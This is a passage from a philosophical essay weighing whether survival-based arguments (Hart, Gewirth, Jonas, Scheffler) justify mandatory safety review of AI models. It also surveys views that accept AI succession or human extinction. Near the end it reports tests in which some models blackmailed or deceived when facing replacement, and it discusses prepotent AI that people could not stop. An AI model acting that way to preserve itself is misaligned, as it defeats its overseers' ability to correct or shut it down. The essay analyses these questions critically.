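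But the review requirement probably isn't part of Hart's minimum. Societies have managed without it so far, and he thought much of any society's law is peculiar to that society or even arbitrary. A supporter of review could reply that the facts have changed. If a single model could kill everyone, a rule about releasing such models might be as basic as the rule against murder. Hart's method allows for this because he derives the rules from facts. But he relies on truisms, which the danger from AI is not. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, found many bold claims with little support, and said it is highly contested whether AI could escape human control at all. They searched for papers in September 2024, so their findings don't cover the latest systems, and weak papers don't show that the risk is small. But the findings do show that a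 premise about the risk is more controversial than "even the strongest must sleep".

Hart's minimum also doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Every society forbids murder, but nearly all allow driving, even though it kills people. Countries with low speed limits and countries with high ones can both be viable, so the wish to survive doesn't determine which limit is right. The dispute over review is also about how much danger to accept and what to give up to reduce it.

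Hart's argument is about the survival of people who live together, not the survival of the human species. In the 1958 lecture he described the aim as survival "in close proximity to our fellows". A society could keep all his rules while its members agreed to have no more children. Extinction would defeat the aim only by killing people who live together.

A more troubling limit is that the rules need not protect everyone. Hart admitted that slave-owning societies had law, and that their members could be morally sensitive to each other while treating the killing of a slave as a waste of property. A society has to protect enough people to keep the system going, and can use force on the rest. Sherwin (1986), in *Opening Hart's Concept of Law*, concludes that the minimum content contains no moral minimum and doesn't even rule out law as mere coercion. This goes slightly too far, because Hart did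 exclude a system that protected nobody, which he thought would be a set of meaningless taboos. But this exclusion is so narrow that it would hardly help most victims. A government could meet Hart's standard if its reviewers checked whether a model endangered the country's citizens but ignored everyone abroad. Hart thought that people without protection would have no reason to obey except fear, and "every moral reason to revolt", but that moral reason doesn't come from his argument about survival.

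Finally, Hart's third step applies only to those who ask how people should live together. Someone who has no interest in the question can leave the discussion without having assumed anything. Even those who stay need only assume that people *generally* aim to live. They can do so without sharing that aim, just as someone can discuss White's best opening in chess without wanting White to win.

### If someone could dominate the rest

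Hart thought that approximate equality, more than the other four truisms, shows why people need mutual restraint. Approximate equality also makes punishment workable, because those who support the law can usually overpower those who break it. Very capable AI could make this truism false. An AI system doesn't sleep, and it could keep watch while the person who controlled it slept.

Critch and Krueger (2020) call the extreme case "prepotent" AI in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. An AI technology is prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and no group of people could stop the transformation even if they all agreed to try. It wouldn't have to be cleverer than people at everything, just as a virus can kill a large animal simply by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond.

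Rules that are necessary because of a fact stop being necessary when the fact changes. In Hart's example, people with impenetrable shells, like giant land crabs, would no longer need rules against violence. He also wrote that men immensely stronger than everyone else might gain much from aggression and little from restraint. His argument therefore gives a dominant AI system, or its owner, no reason to hold back. Everyone else would still want a ban on killing, but they couldn't enforce it against the party they most feared.

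They would still want to live, and Hart thought the only viable arrangement would be for the weak to submit to the strong on the best terms they could get. The aim of survival, which supported mutual restraint among equals, would then support submission. He expected that there would be several strong men, each with followers, who might fight or might keep an uneasy peace and agree to rules about matters not worth a war. His real example was international relations. For centuries, states had been so unequal in strength that organised punishment was impossible, and law did not cover "vital" issues. If governments came to regard the most capable AI models as vital to their power, the review requirement is the sort of rule they would refuse.

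Hart left open whether nuclear weapons would make states roughly equal in power. The United States and the Soviet Union later signed treaties limiting their arsenals, which suggests that states can accept law on vital matters. But each could already destroy the other, so the treaties were between approximate equals and are weak evidence about what a state with a decisive lead in AI would accept.

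Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, note that John Rawls's theory of justice also assumes that no one "can dominate the rest", and that AI systems able to copy themselves easily and last indefinitely might not fit this assumption. They borrow a suggestion from G. A. Cohen, who argued that any principle that depends on facts rests on a deeper one that doesn't. When the facts change, people can return to their deeper convictions about fairness and work out what those require now. This might still justify the duties of the strong to the weak, but those duties would come from fairness rather than from the strong party's wish to survive.

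Inequality could undermine review more directly. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume that those who govern and those who are governed have roughly comparable minds. If an AI system with authority over people were far more capable than they are, it would be difficult both to hold it to account and to correct it, because both depend on people's ability to oversee it. Rost is discussing AI in government, but reviewers would face a similar difficulty with a model whose safety they could not assess.

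The argument is more useful before anyone has become that strong. If mutual restraint depends on approximate equality, people who are still roughly equal have a reason to stop anyone from getting far ahead. Hart doesn't draw this conclusion, though it seems to follow from what he says. But the conclusion supports a somewhat different rule from the review requirement, because a model that obeyed its owner perfectly might pass a safety review and still make the owner too powerful. It is also least persuasive to a developer who expects to get ahead. AI companies aren't yet that powerful, since they still depend on courts, customers and electricity suppliers.

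### Two later appeals to survival

Critch and Krueger set out technical research that might reduce the risk of extinction. They chose extinction partly because people might agree more easily on what counts as extinction, or at least that it should not happen. To build AI that provably benefits humanity, researchers would first have to decide what benefits people, whose preferences are unclear, changeable and often in conflict. Critch and Krueger therefore counted a prepotent AI as misaligned only if humanity couldn't survive it. Hart had similarly based his argument on survival alone because he thought people's other purposes in living together were too varied to support further rules.

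Critch and Krueger are probably right that agreement is easiest on human survival, but this standard is very low. A system that kept a few thousand people alive in a zoo would not be misaligned by their definition, and they accept that other thresholds might suit other purposes. Even extinction has disputed cases, and they leave open whether humanity would be extinct if only digital copies of human minds remained.

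Critch and Krueger's closest equivalent to a truism is human fragility. People need oxygen, liquid water and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can operate in space. Most large changes to the Earth would therefore kill us, and Critch and Krueger infer that a prepotent AI would probably do so too if nobody worked to make it safe. They set aside the question of how much work would be enough. They also say that they are not trying to show that preventing extinction overrides other ethical priorities, so they offer a goal that people might agree on but no rule that anyone must follow.

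In 2020 they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. Three years later, the heads of leading AI companies were publicly warning about it. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people who worked in AI had signed it when Roose reported on it for the New York Times in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. According to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, kept the statement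 short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics.

The sentence left out any duty along with the specifics. It states a priority rather than a requirement, and doesn't name anyone who has to act. So Amodei didn't go back on anything he had signed in 2023 when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without the AI Security Institute's tests. The organisers hoped to create common knowledge of how many experts were worried, so each signatory could see that the others shared the concern. That makes the goal more than one each person holds privately, but the signatories didn't commit to pursuing it together.

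The sentence still had some influence. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its warning to the European Parliament in September 2023, as Bareis and colleagues recount. The Center for AI Safety also helped draft SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have created an oversight board, required safety testing and held AI companies legally liable. Critics objected that such bills drew attention away from the harms AI was already causing, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed this one in 2024. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a later statement from the Future of Life Institute, goes further than the 2023 sentence. Its demands include independent safety standards, rigorous oversight and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. These demands are much closer to the review requirement, but someone who wants humanity to survive can reject any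 of them.

Hart's argument would give the members of a society reason to adopt the review requirement only if they couldn't go on living together without it. The requirement would bind developers once the society had accepted it. But the argument gives no such reason to a developer who doesn't care about living with other people, or who has become strong enough not to need their restraint.

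## People who would accept the end of humanity, and arguments meant to bind them

Hart could leave the suicide club out of his argument because he was asking how people who intend to keep living should live together. Some people think the end of humanity would be acceptable or even good, and a few of them work in AI, so an appeal to survival that is supposed to bind every AI developer can't leave them out as easily.

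Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, asks why exactly it would be bad if an AI system far more intelligent than people killed everyone. The paper separates Going Extinct, the process by which people die out, from Being Extinct, the state of affairs afterwards. Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be bad if it made people suffer or killed them early against their will. They disagree about Being Extinct:

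- Equivalence views hold that it doesn't matter. Extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths that lead to it.
- Further-loss views hold that it is also bad, because it rules out future happiness, art and science, or removes the only beings who can act on moral reasons.
- Pro-extinctionist views hold that it would be better than humanity's continuing, for instance because human suffering would stop.

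Suppose an AI system persuades everyone, with good arguments and no coercion, that having children is wrong. The last person dies about 120 years later. Torres, who holds an equivalence view with some qualifications, thinks equivalence theorists would have no objection. A pro-extinctionist would be pleased. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held a further-loss view, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

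If the system instead killed everyone with drones, nearly all of these people would condemn the killing, including most pro-extinctionists. Torres finds only a few exceptions, such as the Gaia Liberation Front, which called for killing all humans for the sake of the environment.

Most people who reject the goal of human survival still don't want a machine to kill everyone. Someone defending the review requirement could therefore replace the premise that everyone wants humanity to survive with the premise that almost nobody wants AI to kill everyone. Most of the dissenters would accept the new premise, but it covers less, because it gives reviewers no reason to object to a model that gently leads people, with their consent, to stop having children.

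### People who welcome AI successors

Some people who say that humanity should survive define "humanity" more broadly than our species. Torres quotes Nick Bostrom's definition of it as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count as "human" any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, biological or not. On definitions like these, AI systems could replace *Homo sapiens* and humanity would still exist. Someone who hopes to build machines that will replace our species can therefore sign the same statement against human extinction as someone who wants our species to survive.

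Richard Sutton is probably the best-known scientist who looks forward to AI successors. He won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons why "succession" to AI or to technologically enhanced humans is inevitable. He argued that nobody can decide for humanity as a whole and people don't agree on how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

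Someone could accept this whole prediction with horror. Sutton is a dissenter because of his attitude toward it. He told Patel that the universe began with dust, the dust formed stars, life arose on their planets, and life is now giving rise to designed minds. He thinks people should be proud of their part in this. It seems to him that we can choose whether to regard the new minds as our offspring or as strangers. He also thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change than someone who likes things as they are.

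Sutton's views can sound harsher in other people's accounts. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, a summary of a 2023 discussion, also reports that Sutton opposed resisting the rise of AI, but adds that he hoped people and AI systems would collaborate peacefully. He doesn't seem to want anyone killed, and he told Patel it was very important that any change be voluntary rather than imposed on people.

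Sutton also doubts common goals in general. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that, at a conference in Edmonton, he listed letters calling for a pause in AI, limits on computing power and efforts to align AI with people's goals as examples of "centralized control". He prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he proposed this as an alternative to a common purpose. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) again opposed centralized control based on fear or safety. If he is right, looking for a shared goal behind AI rules is a mistake.

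But agents with different goals can't cooperate for long if one of them may kill the others, so decentralised cooperation needs at least something like Hart's minimum. And if change has to be voluntary, somebody should check that a new model won't impose change on people who never agreed to it. Sutton presumably wouldn't choose compulsory review, but his own principle gives him some reason to want a check.

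Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* makes a more careful case for successors. Most people accept that we shouldn't greatly harm future generations for a small benefit to ourselves. It would be wrong, for example, to go on heating the planet for profit, even though our choices also affect which people will be born. Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this has no good way to deny that we should greatly benefit future generations when it takes only a small sacrifice. If the identities of future people depend on what we do, we can't make particular future people better or worse off. We can only choose between a future with more well-being and one with less. He then assumes that we will be able to build conscious artificial creatures that don't age, aren't cruel, and have much better lives than ours. Land, energy and materials would do more good supporting them than supporting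 us. He concludes that we should arrange for our own extinction and leave the world to them.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. He imagines each generation having fewer children, or artificial ones, so that the last humans live in comfort with their artificial descendants for company. He declines to say whether replacement is a duty or merely the "good and decent" thing to do, since people may have a right to choose what kind of children to have. This makes his position compatible with outside review, since a model that killed people would break his conditions, and so would one that took over the planet and felt nothing. He assumes we could build creatures without our vices, but a developer can't assume that a model it is about to release lacks them.

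The people who hold such views may be few, but some work in AI. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium in New York in September 2025 about building a "worthy successor" to humanity, with guests from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's company xAI. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said he would be okay with humans not surviving, because AI systems learn from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. The guests did not necessarily support the idea, and one remark is weak evidence about a company. Still, if only a handful of companies can build the most capable models, it matters more whether their staff share the goal of human survival than whether the public does.

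### People who think existence is a harm

David Benatar, a South African philosopher, thinks humanity should die out, for reasons that have nothing to do with machines. He is an antinatalist, which means he believes it is wrong to have children. Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, restates the argument he is best known for, which rests on four claims:

1. It is bad when there is pain.
2. It is good when there is pleasure.
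3. It is good when there is no pain, even if nobody exists to benefit.
4. It isn't bad when there is no pleasure, unless somebody is missing out on it.

Benatar argues that never existing would have been better for a person than living, however good her life is. If she had never existed, she would have avoided her pains, which he counts as a real advantage. She would also have gone without her pleasures, but he doesn't count that as a disadvantage, because nobody would have been deprived of them. His reasoning implies that coming into existence harmed her even if she had eighty happy years and one headache.

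Most people find this incredible, but the claims behind it explain some common judgements. We think we have a duty not to create someone who would be miserable, but no duty to create someone who would be happy. It is odd to have a child for the child's own sake, but not odd to avoid having one for the child's sake. Parents can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that they had the child, but nobody can regret, for a happy child's sake, that the child never existed. We are sad for people who suffer in distant places, but not for the happy people who might have lived on uninhabited islands. Benatar thinks his four claims explain all of these judgements better than any rival theory. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz suggested instead that starting a life is permissible if and only if the life would be worth continuing. Benatar replied that this only restates the judgement about our duties.

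A better reply is that pleasure can make up for pain within a life without giving anyone a reason to create that life. The eighty good years then outweigh the headache, so creating the woman does her no harm, but nobody had a duty to create her. This keeps the judgement about duties and avoids Benatar's conclusion. He thinks that accepting his four claims rules out this reply, because it means agreeing that her pleasures are no advantage over never existing. But claim 4 is only that their absence isn't bad, and it doesn't obviously follow that their presence can't compensate her for anything.

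Even if Benatar is right, his view doesn't justify carelessness by a developer. Torres explains that Benatar distinguishes "killing-extinction" from "dying-extinction" and accepts only dying-extinction, in which people stop having children. Benatar even allows that creating some new people might be justified to keep the last generation's lives from being too wretched. Other antinatalists don't want extinction at all. Lo Sapio (2024), in *Antinatalist Procreationism and Humanity’s Cosmic Significance*, accepts having children in limited circumstances to prevent it.

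### People who don't put human interests first

Someone can hope that humanity survives and still deny that this should settle what we do about AI. Bostrom (2024) raises an unusual version of this view in a draft, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more beings whose preferences prevail on the largest scale. They might be very advanced civilisations, superintelligent machines, gods, or whoever is running the simulation if our world is one. These beings may have norms among themselves, and we may have moral and prudential reasons to respect those norms. Bostrom compares us to a passenger in a sleeping compartment whose companions have all asked to keep the window open. The passenger may have moral reason to leave it open even if he is strong enough to close it.

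He infers that any superintelligence we build should be a good "cosmic citizen", and that an exclusive focus on the welfare of humans and other creatures on Earth "may be objectionable and unwise". He doesn't say that our extinction would be acceptable. He suggests that the host may well want us to solve AI alignment first, but would probably dislike a delay that made it much more likely that we never build superintelligence.

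Bostrom contrasts two six-month pauses. In one, a developer with a year's lead stops voluntarily to check its safety mechanisms. In the other, campaigners persuade world leaders to ban work on advanced models everywhere. He thinks the global ban is more likely to become permanent, because opinion may harden and the agencies enforcing it may gain power they want to keep. The review requirement has features of both. A developer can end the delay by satisfying the reviewers, but they would belong to an institution that could grow more demanding.

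Nobody knows what the host wants, or whether it exists, and Bostrom himself can't tell whether developing superintelligence later would produce the kind the host prefers. But a less exotic form of his view is easy to accept. Animals matter morally, and conscious machines might too. If so, even people who want humanity to survive can't conclude that a developer must adopt a measure just because it helps humanity survive.

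### What a few dissenters do to a shared goal

Dearnaley guessed that 99.9% of people would avoid an action that would kill everyone. If he is right, about 8 million people would not avoid it. Whether they are a problem for the argument depends on how a requirement is supposed to follow from the shared goal.

If each person's requirement comes from their own goal, people who don't share the goal don't weaken the requirement for anyone else, but it doesn't apply to them. That would be tolerable for a rule about brushing teeth, but it is a serious defect in a rule about releasing models that might kill everyone, because the developers most likely to break the rule are also the ones it doesn't apply to.

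A goal doesn't bind dissenters just because almost everyone else has it. Suppose 99 households in a street want the hundredth to paint its door green. The owner has no duty to do it. If the same neighbours want him to stop storing petrol in his hallway, he does have a duty to stop, but that is because of the fire risk. The majority is 99 to 1 in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Elections and surveys may give a government authority to act, but that requires a principle about when a minority must accept what others have decided, and the dissenter may not already accept that principle.

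Having more people on your side makes it easier to stop dissenters, but it doesn't prove them wrong. *Response to nostalgebraist*, a blog post by a self-described "doomer" on whether humans should mind if AI inherits the future, cheerfully accepts this limit. The writer doesn't believe in objective moral truths and admits that a person born a sadist would value causing pain. "But I wasn't," the writer says, and so intends to oppose the sadists and recruit anybody who feels the same way. The post also claims that moral appeals to sociopaths don't work, but that appeals to their interest in staying out of prison sometimes do. The majority can likewise threaten a developer who refuses review, and the developer will comply if the penalty is large enough. But the penalty only gives the developer a motive, as it would Foot's uncaring man, and doesn't explain why refusing review was wrong.

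The majority may also have good reasons to resist. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, discusses a story by Bernard Williams in which wise, benevolent aliens conclude that their part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Williams thought we should fight them even if we couldn't fault their impartial reasoning, because we owe some loyalty to humanity. D'Alessandro takes this seriously and adds non-moral reasons, such as the long-term plans that extinction would ruin. He concludes that we should prefer a safe AI system to a moral one when the two conflict and the danger is great enough. This is a fair answer to the charge that defending one's own species is selfish. But it won't persuade someone at the New York symposium who feels no such loyalty, or whose long-term plan is to create a successor to humanity.

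### Scheffler on what people value now

Samuel Scheffler's argument might reach some of these people, because it starts from whatever they already value. In his Berkeley lectures, *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) considered how much people depend on others living on after them. He asked his audience to imagine two cases, which *After the Meteor Strike* in the London Review of Books summarises. In the first, you live a normal lifespan, but a meteor destroys all human life thirty days after your death. In the second, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, the whole species becomes infertile. Neither disaster shortens your life, and infertility doesn't shorten the lives of people you know.

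Scheffler predicts that we would nonetheless react with "profound dismay". Some projects, such as a long search for a cancer cure, would plainly lose their point because there would soon be no patients. He thinks people would also get less from food, sex and music, even though these pleasures don't obviously depend on the future. He expects widespread "apathy, anomie, and despair", as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Death and the Afterlife*. If he is right, people are less egoistic than they think, because their confidence that others will live after them does more to make their lives matter to them than any belief in their own afterlife.

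This helps with a problem that Dearnaley's advice did not solve. An 80-year-old developer may have hardly any self-interested reason to prevent a catastrophe in 2090. But if her work, her university and her favourite music matter to her partly because people will carry them on, that catastrophe threatens the value of what she is doing today. She then has a reason to prevent it even if she never thought of human survival as one of her goals. Torres also quotes Scheffler's related point that valuing something involves wanting it to last. A person who values friendship or good jokes has some reason to mind if all friendship and joking are about to end.

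The argument still works only on people who have the right values, and it rests on a guess about how they would feel. Perhaps many would adapt. People whose projects can finish within a lifetime, such as raising the children they already have or learning the cello, might find enough in them to live well, even if they were sorry about what comes after. Also, extinction is certain in Scheffler's cases. People lived under the threat of nuclear war for decades without losing interest in everyday life, so a 5% risk may not make anyone's life much less meaningful.

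Dissenters can answer these arguments. Benatar can accept everything said about the last generation's misery and reply that sparing all later generations from being born justifies it. Sutton has an easier reply, because although Scheffler has shown that many of our projects need successors, some of those successors might not need to be human. If a physicist wants someone to complete her theory after she dies, a machine might do it better than her students would.

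### Gewirth's argument from acting at all

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive a moral requirement from something that nobody can give up while still doing anything. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he argued that anyone who acts is already committed to respecting others. In outline:

1. I act for purposes.
2. I can't achieve purposes in general without freedom and well-being, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
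3. So I must claim a right to freedom and well-being.
4. I claim this right because I am an agent who has purposes, so I must grant the same right to every such agent.

"Freedom" here means control over one's own behaviour, and "well-being" means what a person needs to act successfully, beginning with life and health. The conclusion, which Gewirth called the Principle of Generic Consistency, is that I must respect these conditions in everyone else as well as in myself.

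If Gewirth's argument works, it applies to everyone the earlier arguments did not, because it requires only that people act for purposes, not that they care about humanity or want it to continue. Benatar acts for purposes when he writes a paper against having children, and so does a developer who wants machines to inherit the Earth. They can escape the argument only by ceasing to act. Gewirth claims that agents contradict themselves if they deny that people have rights, but he doesn't claim to have shown that rights exist independently of anybody's point of view.

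Nearly all the difficulty is in the move from step 2 to step 3. Two people in a desert find one flask of water, and each will die without it. Each can truthfully say "I need this" and may fight for it, but neither has to believe that the other does wrong by fighting back. Needing something, even desperately, seems different from having a right to it. Several philosophers, including Bernard Williams, objected along these lines. Alasdair MacIntyre added that claims to rights make sense only in societies that have rules about them, and people may have needs without living in such a society.

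Gewirth replied that I can't be indifferent to interference. If I said that others may take away my freedom, I would be accepting the loss of something I have just called necessary for all my purposes. So I must hold that others ought not to take it, which is to claim a right. But the people in the desert can instead refuse to accept the loss and resist it with all their strength, without making any claim about what the other person may do.

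Deryck Beyleveld defended Gewirth at length in *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991). He thinks critics mistake the "ought" in step 3 for a moral one. It is made from the agent's own point of view and rests on the agent's own needs, so it doesn't imply that other people have any reason to follow it. Morality enters only at step 4. There the agent might try to limit the right by saying, "I have it because I am clever." But he would need freedom just as much if he were less clever, so he would still have to claim the right. The only reason he can consistently give is that he is an agent, and everyone else can give the same reason.

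That is a good answer to agents who want to make exceptions of themselves, but it makes the argument depend more on step 4. A chess player who must protect her own king knows that her opponent must protect his, and she attacks it anyway. If my claim rests only on my needs, consistency requires me to admit that you will make the same claim based on yours, but it doesn't obviously require me to give way. Beyleveld would say that my claim, unlike the chess player's, was already a claim to a right, so consistency requires me to recognise yours. But the original dispute was about whether an agent must ever claim a right.

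Beyleveld has also offered a more modest version for people who already believe in human rights. They need only accept that any such rights must protect what people need in order to act at all. This seems right, and most governments say they believe in human rights. But this version isn't meant to convince people who don't believe in them.

If Gewirth's original argument succeeds, it would support the review requirement better than an appeal to survival does, because a developer who exposes people to a serious risk of death threatens their ability to do anything at all. It would not forbid humanity from choosing to die out, since people who freely decide not to have children violate nobody's freedom, so Benatar could accept it without abandoning antinatalism. The argument does not settle how small a risk must be before imposing it is compatible with other people's rights, or whether outside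 review is the best way to reduce that risk.

### Gewirth's principle applied to AI

The principle protects agents, not humans as such, so it might one day protect AI systems. A conference paper from the University of Brighton, presented in April 2026, examines what this would mean for AI governance. It starts from Anthropic's tests of 16 models in simulated companies, where some models resorted to blackmail or deception when they faced replacement or a threat to their goals. The paper uses the term "ostensible agency" for this behaviour, because the models act as though they had purposes, whether or not they do. It treats ostensible agency as enough to call for precaution, but not enough to make the models full moral persons.

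It borrows a rule of precaution from Beyleveld and Shaun Pattinson. Under this rule, someone who doesn't know whether something is an agent should treat it as one, because otherwise they may violate its rights. The exception is when doing so creates a greater risk of harm to another agent. That risk depends on both the likelihood of harm and the importance of what is at stake, with life coming before less basic goods.

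Under this approach, institutions must minimize serious threats to people's lives, basic well-being and freedom. The paper suggests that this may call for strict liability, meaning that a company would have to pay for harm done by its autonomous systems even if it had not been careless. When an AI system's continued operation conflicts with human safety, people may contain it or shut it down, unless a less restrictive measure would be enough. Dearnaley feared that giving moral weight to powerful AI systems would put everyone at risk, but here their interests could count and still be outweighed by human safety in the cases he was worried about.

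That priority may not be permanent, because it depends partly on our being much more certain that humans are agents than that machines are. If the evidence for machine agency became overwhelming, humans would have no special status under Gewirth's principle, and the reviewers might have to consider how releasing the model, or refusing to release it, would affect the model itself.

### Jonas and the duty that there be people

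The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that humanity has an unconditional duty to exist. As Torres explains, Jonas thought humans are the only known creatures that can take moral responsibility for what they do, which makes us "the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world", and that if we disappeared, morality would too. From this he drew a new imperative, that we must not act in ways that destroy the future possibility of human life.

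Jonas also argued that a person may gamble with their own life, and sometimes may even have to gamble with other people's, but may never gamble with the existence of humanity, least of all to improve life for people who are already doing well enough. No individual's consent could make that gamble permissible, because it would also risk the future of people who can't be asked. When the stakes are this high, he thought, we should give more weight to predictions of disaster than to predictions of success.

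Jonas's rule is much stricter than weighing costs and benefits. Under the formula for Dearnaley's advice, a developer who thought a delay harmful enough could reasonably refuse a measure that cut the risk of extinction from 5% to 4%. Under Jonas's rule, a developer who accepts an avoidable 5% risk of extinction for the sake of better medicines does wrong, however good the medicines are. Jonas gives supporters of outside review almost everything they could ask for, because the duty holds whatever the developer wants and applies to risks as well as certainties.

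Jonas's rule against staking humanity's existence may be too strict. Reviewers can never show that a new model poses zero risk, so a ban on any chance of extinction would rule out every release, and probably much biological research. Refusing to release a model could also be a gamble if that model might have helped stop a pandemic. The rule needs a threshold below which a risk doesn't count as staking humanity, and Jonas doesn't supply a number.

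The deeper objection is that Jonas assumes what he has to prove. He argues that there must be people because without them nobody could bear responsibility, but this assumes that there must be someone to bear it. Responsible people have duties while they exist, as a night watchman has duties during his shift. It doesn't follow that there must always be a watchman, especially if there is nothing left to guard. Benatar would say that an empty world deprives nobody of morality, and an equivalence theorist would ask whom its absence harms. Jonas can answer them only if a world with responsibility is better than a world without it, which they both deny.

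Jonas saw the problem. He first presented the imperative as an axiom and doubted that anyone could prove it easily, or perhaps at all without religion. Later in the book he tried to support it with a theory of nature, arguing that living things pursue purposes and that a world with purposes is better than one without them. His most vivid example is a newborn baby, whose mere breathing, he thought, obliges the people around it to look after it. Hardly anyone would deny that duty, but it concerns a baby who already exists, so the example doesn't support a duty to keep having children. Jonas also infers that living things *ought* to exist from the fact that they strive, which is the kind of step Hume complained about.

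Jonas's argument also protects our species less than it seems to. He valued humans for their capacity for responsibility. If machines acquired that capacity, morality would still exist in the world without us, and Shiller could ask Jonas why the beings capable of responsibility have to be human.

Scheffler's argument would give a developer a reason to accept the review requirement only if the developer values something that depends on humanity's survival and that machines couldn't carry on instead. Gewirth's argument would bind every developer who acts for purposes, if needing freedom and well-being really commits an agent to claiming a right to them. Jonas's would bind every developer if it is true that there must be people. Under Gewirth's or Jonas's argument, a developer who stopped caring about humanity would still have a duty, but a developer could avoid the review requirement by showing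 that the model posed no serious danger or that another safeguard worked at least as well.

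## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and the weight of public preferences

Gewirth and Jonas looked for duties that hold regardless of what anyone wants. By contrast, the Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people have signed since October 2025, makes its rule depend partly on what the public wants.

### A ban that lasts until the public agrees

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far outperforms every human at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the project had "strong public buy-in". The institute released the Statement on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025)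 reported. It has collected at least 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō. The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), lists among the signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and former Obama adviser Susan Rice.

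The demand for scientific consensus resembles the review requirement, because both make a developer wait until outsiders accept that its system is safe. The review requirement has no counterpart to the demand for public buy-in. If scientists agreed tomorrow on a safe way to build superintelligence, but most people still didn't want it because they liked having jobs, the ban would stay. The Statement therefore lets the public veto even a harmless system, and a wish to survive can't justify that veto because such a system doesn't threaten survival.

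Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, called it "a proposal to require adequate safety measures", but it also requires public support. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, defended that second requirement. "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," he said. He added that the institute had asked, but its survey covered only 2,000 Americans.

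Much of the early criticism was about how a ban would work. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who signed the statement, covers the main exchanges. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump administration, thought that any version precise enough to enforce "would not feel nice to sign". Mowshowitz understood him to fear that a worldwide ban would need a global body with almost unchecked power. Ball also couldn't see how existing research could continue under a rule of "until proven safe". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The writer Scott Alexander defended vague statements of intent because they let people see how many others agree, and somebody can then work out a plan. That seems a fair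 defence of signing, but it leaves the details to other proposals, such as the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). According to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*, other critics accuse the institute of slowing innovation and helping China.

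One of Mowshowitz's readers challenged the buy-in condition by asking whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met it. The examples are a little unfair, since hardly anyone thought mobile phones might kill everyone. But people often come to like things they would have refused beforehand, and the Statement leaves open whether their earlier or later wishes count. Developers could also change those wishes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, remembers hearing there that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence) so that people wouldn't get angry and stop it. A good enough advertising campaign could satisfy the buy-in condition without making any system safer, and the scientific condition would then be the only remaining barrier.

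### What the polls measured

The survey that the Future of Life Institute published with the Statement seems to show that most Americans agree with it. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of the 2,000 U.S. adults surveyed thought developers should not build superhuman AI until they can prove it safe and controllable, or should never build it. Tegmark went further in the press release and said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence.

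Neither figure quite measures support for the Statement. The full results are in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) by Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the survey. The 64% includes 30% who think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, so only about 34% chose something like a temporary ban, and the option they chose didn't mention public support. The 95% is everyone except the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible". It includes people who weren't sure and roughly 11% who were content to leave superhuman AI to normal business.

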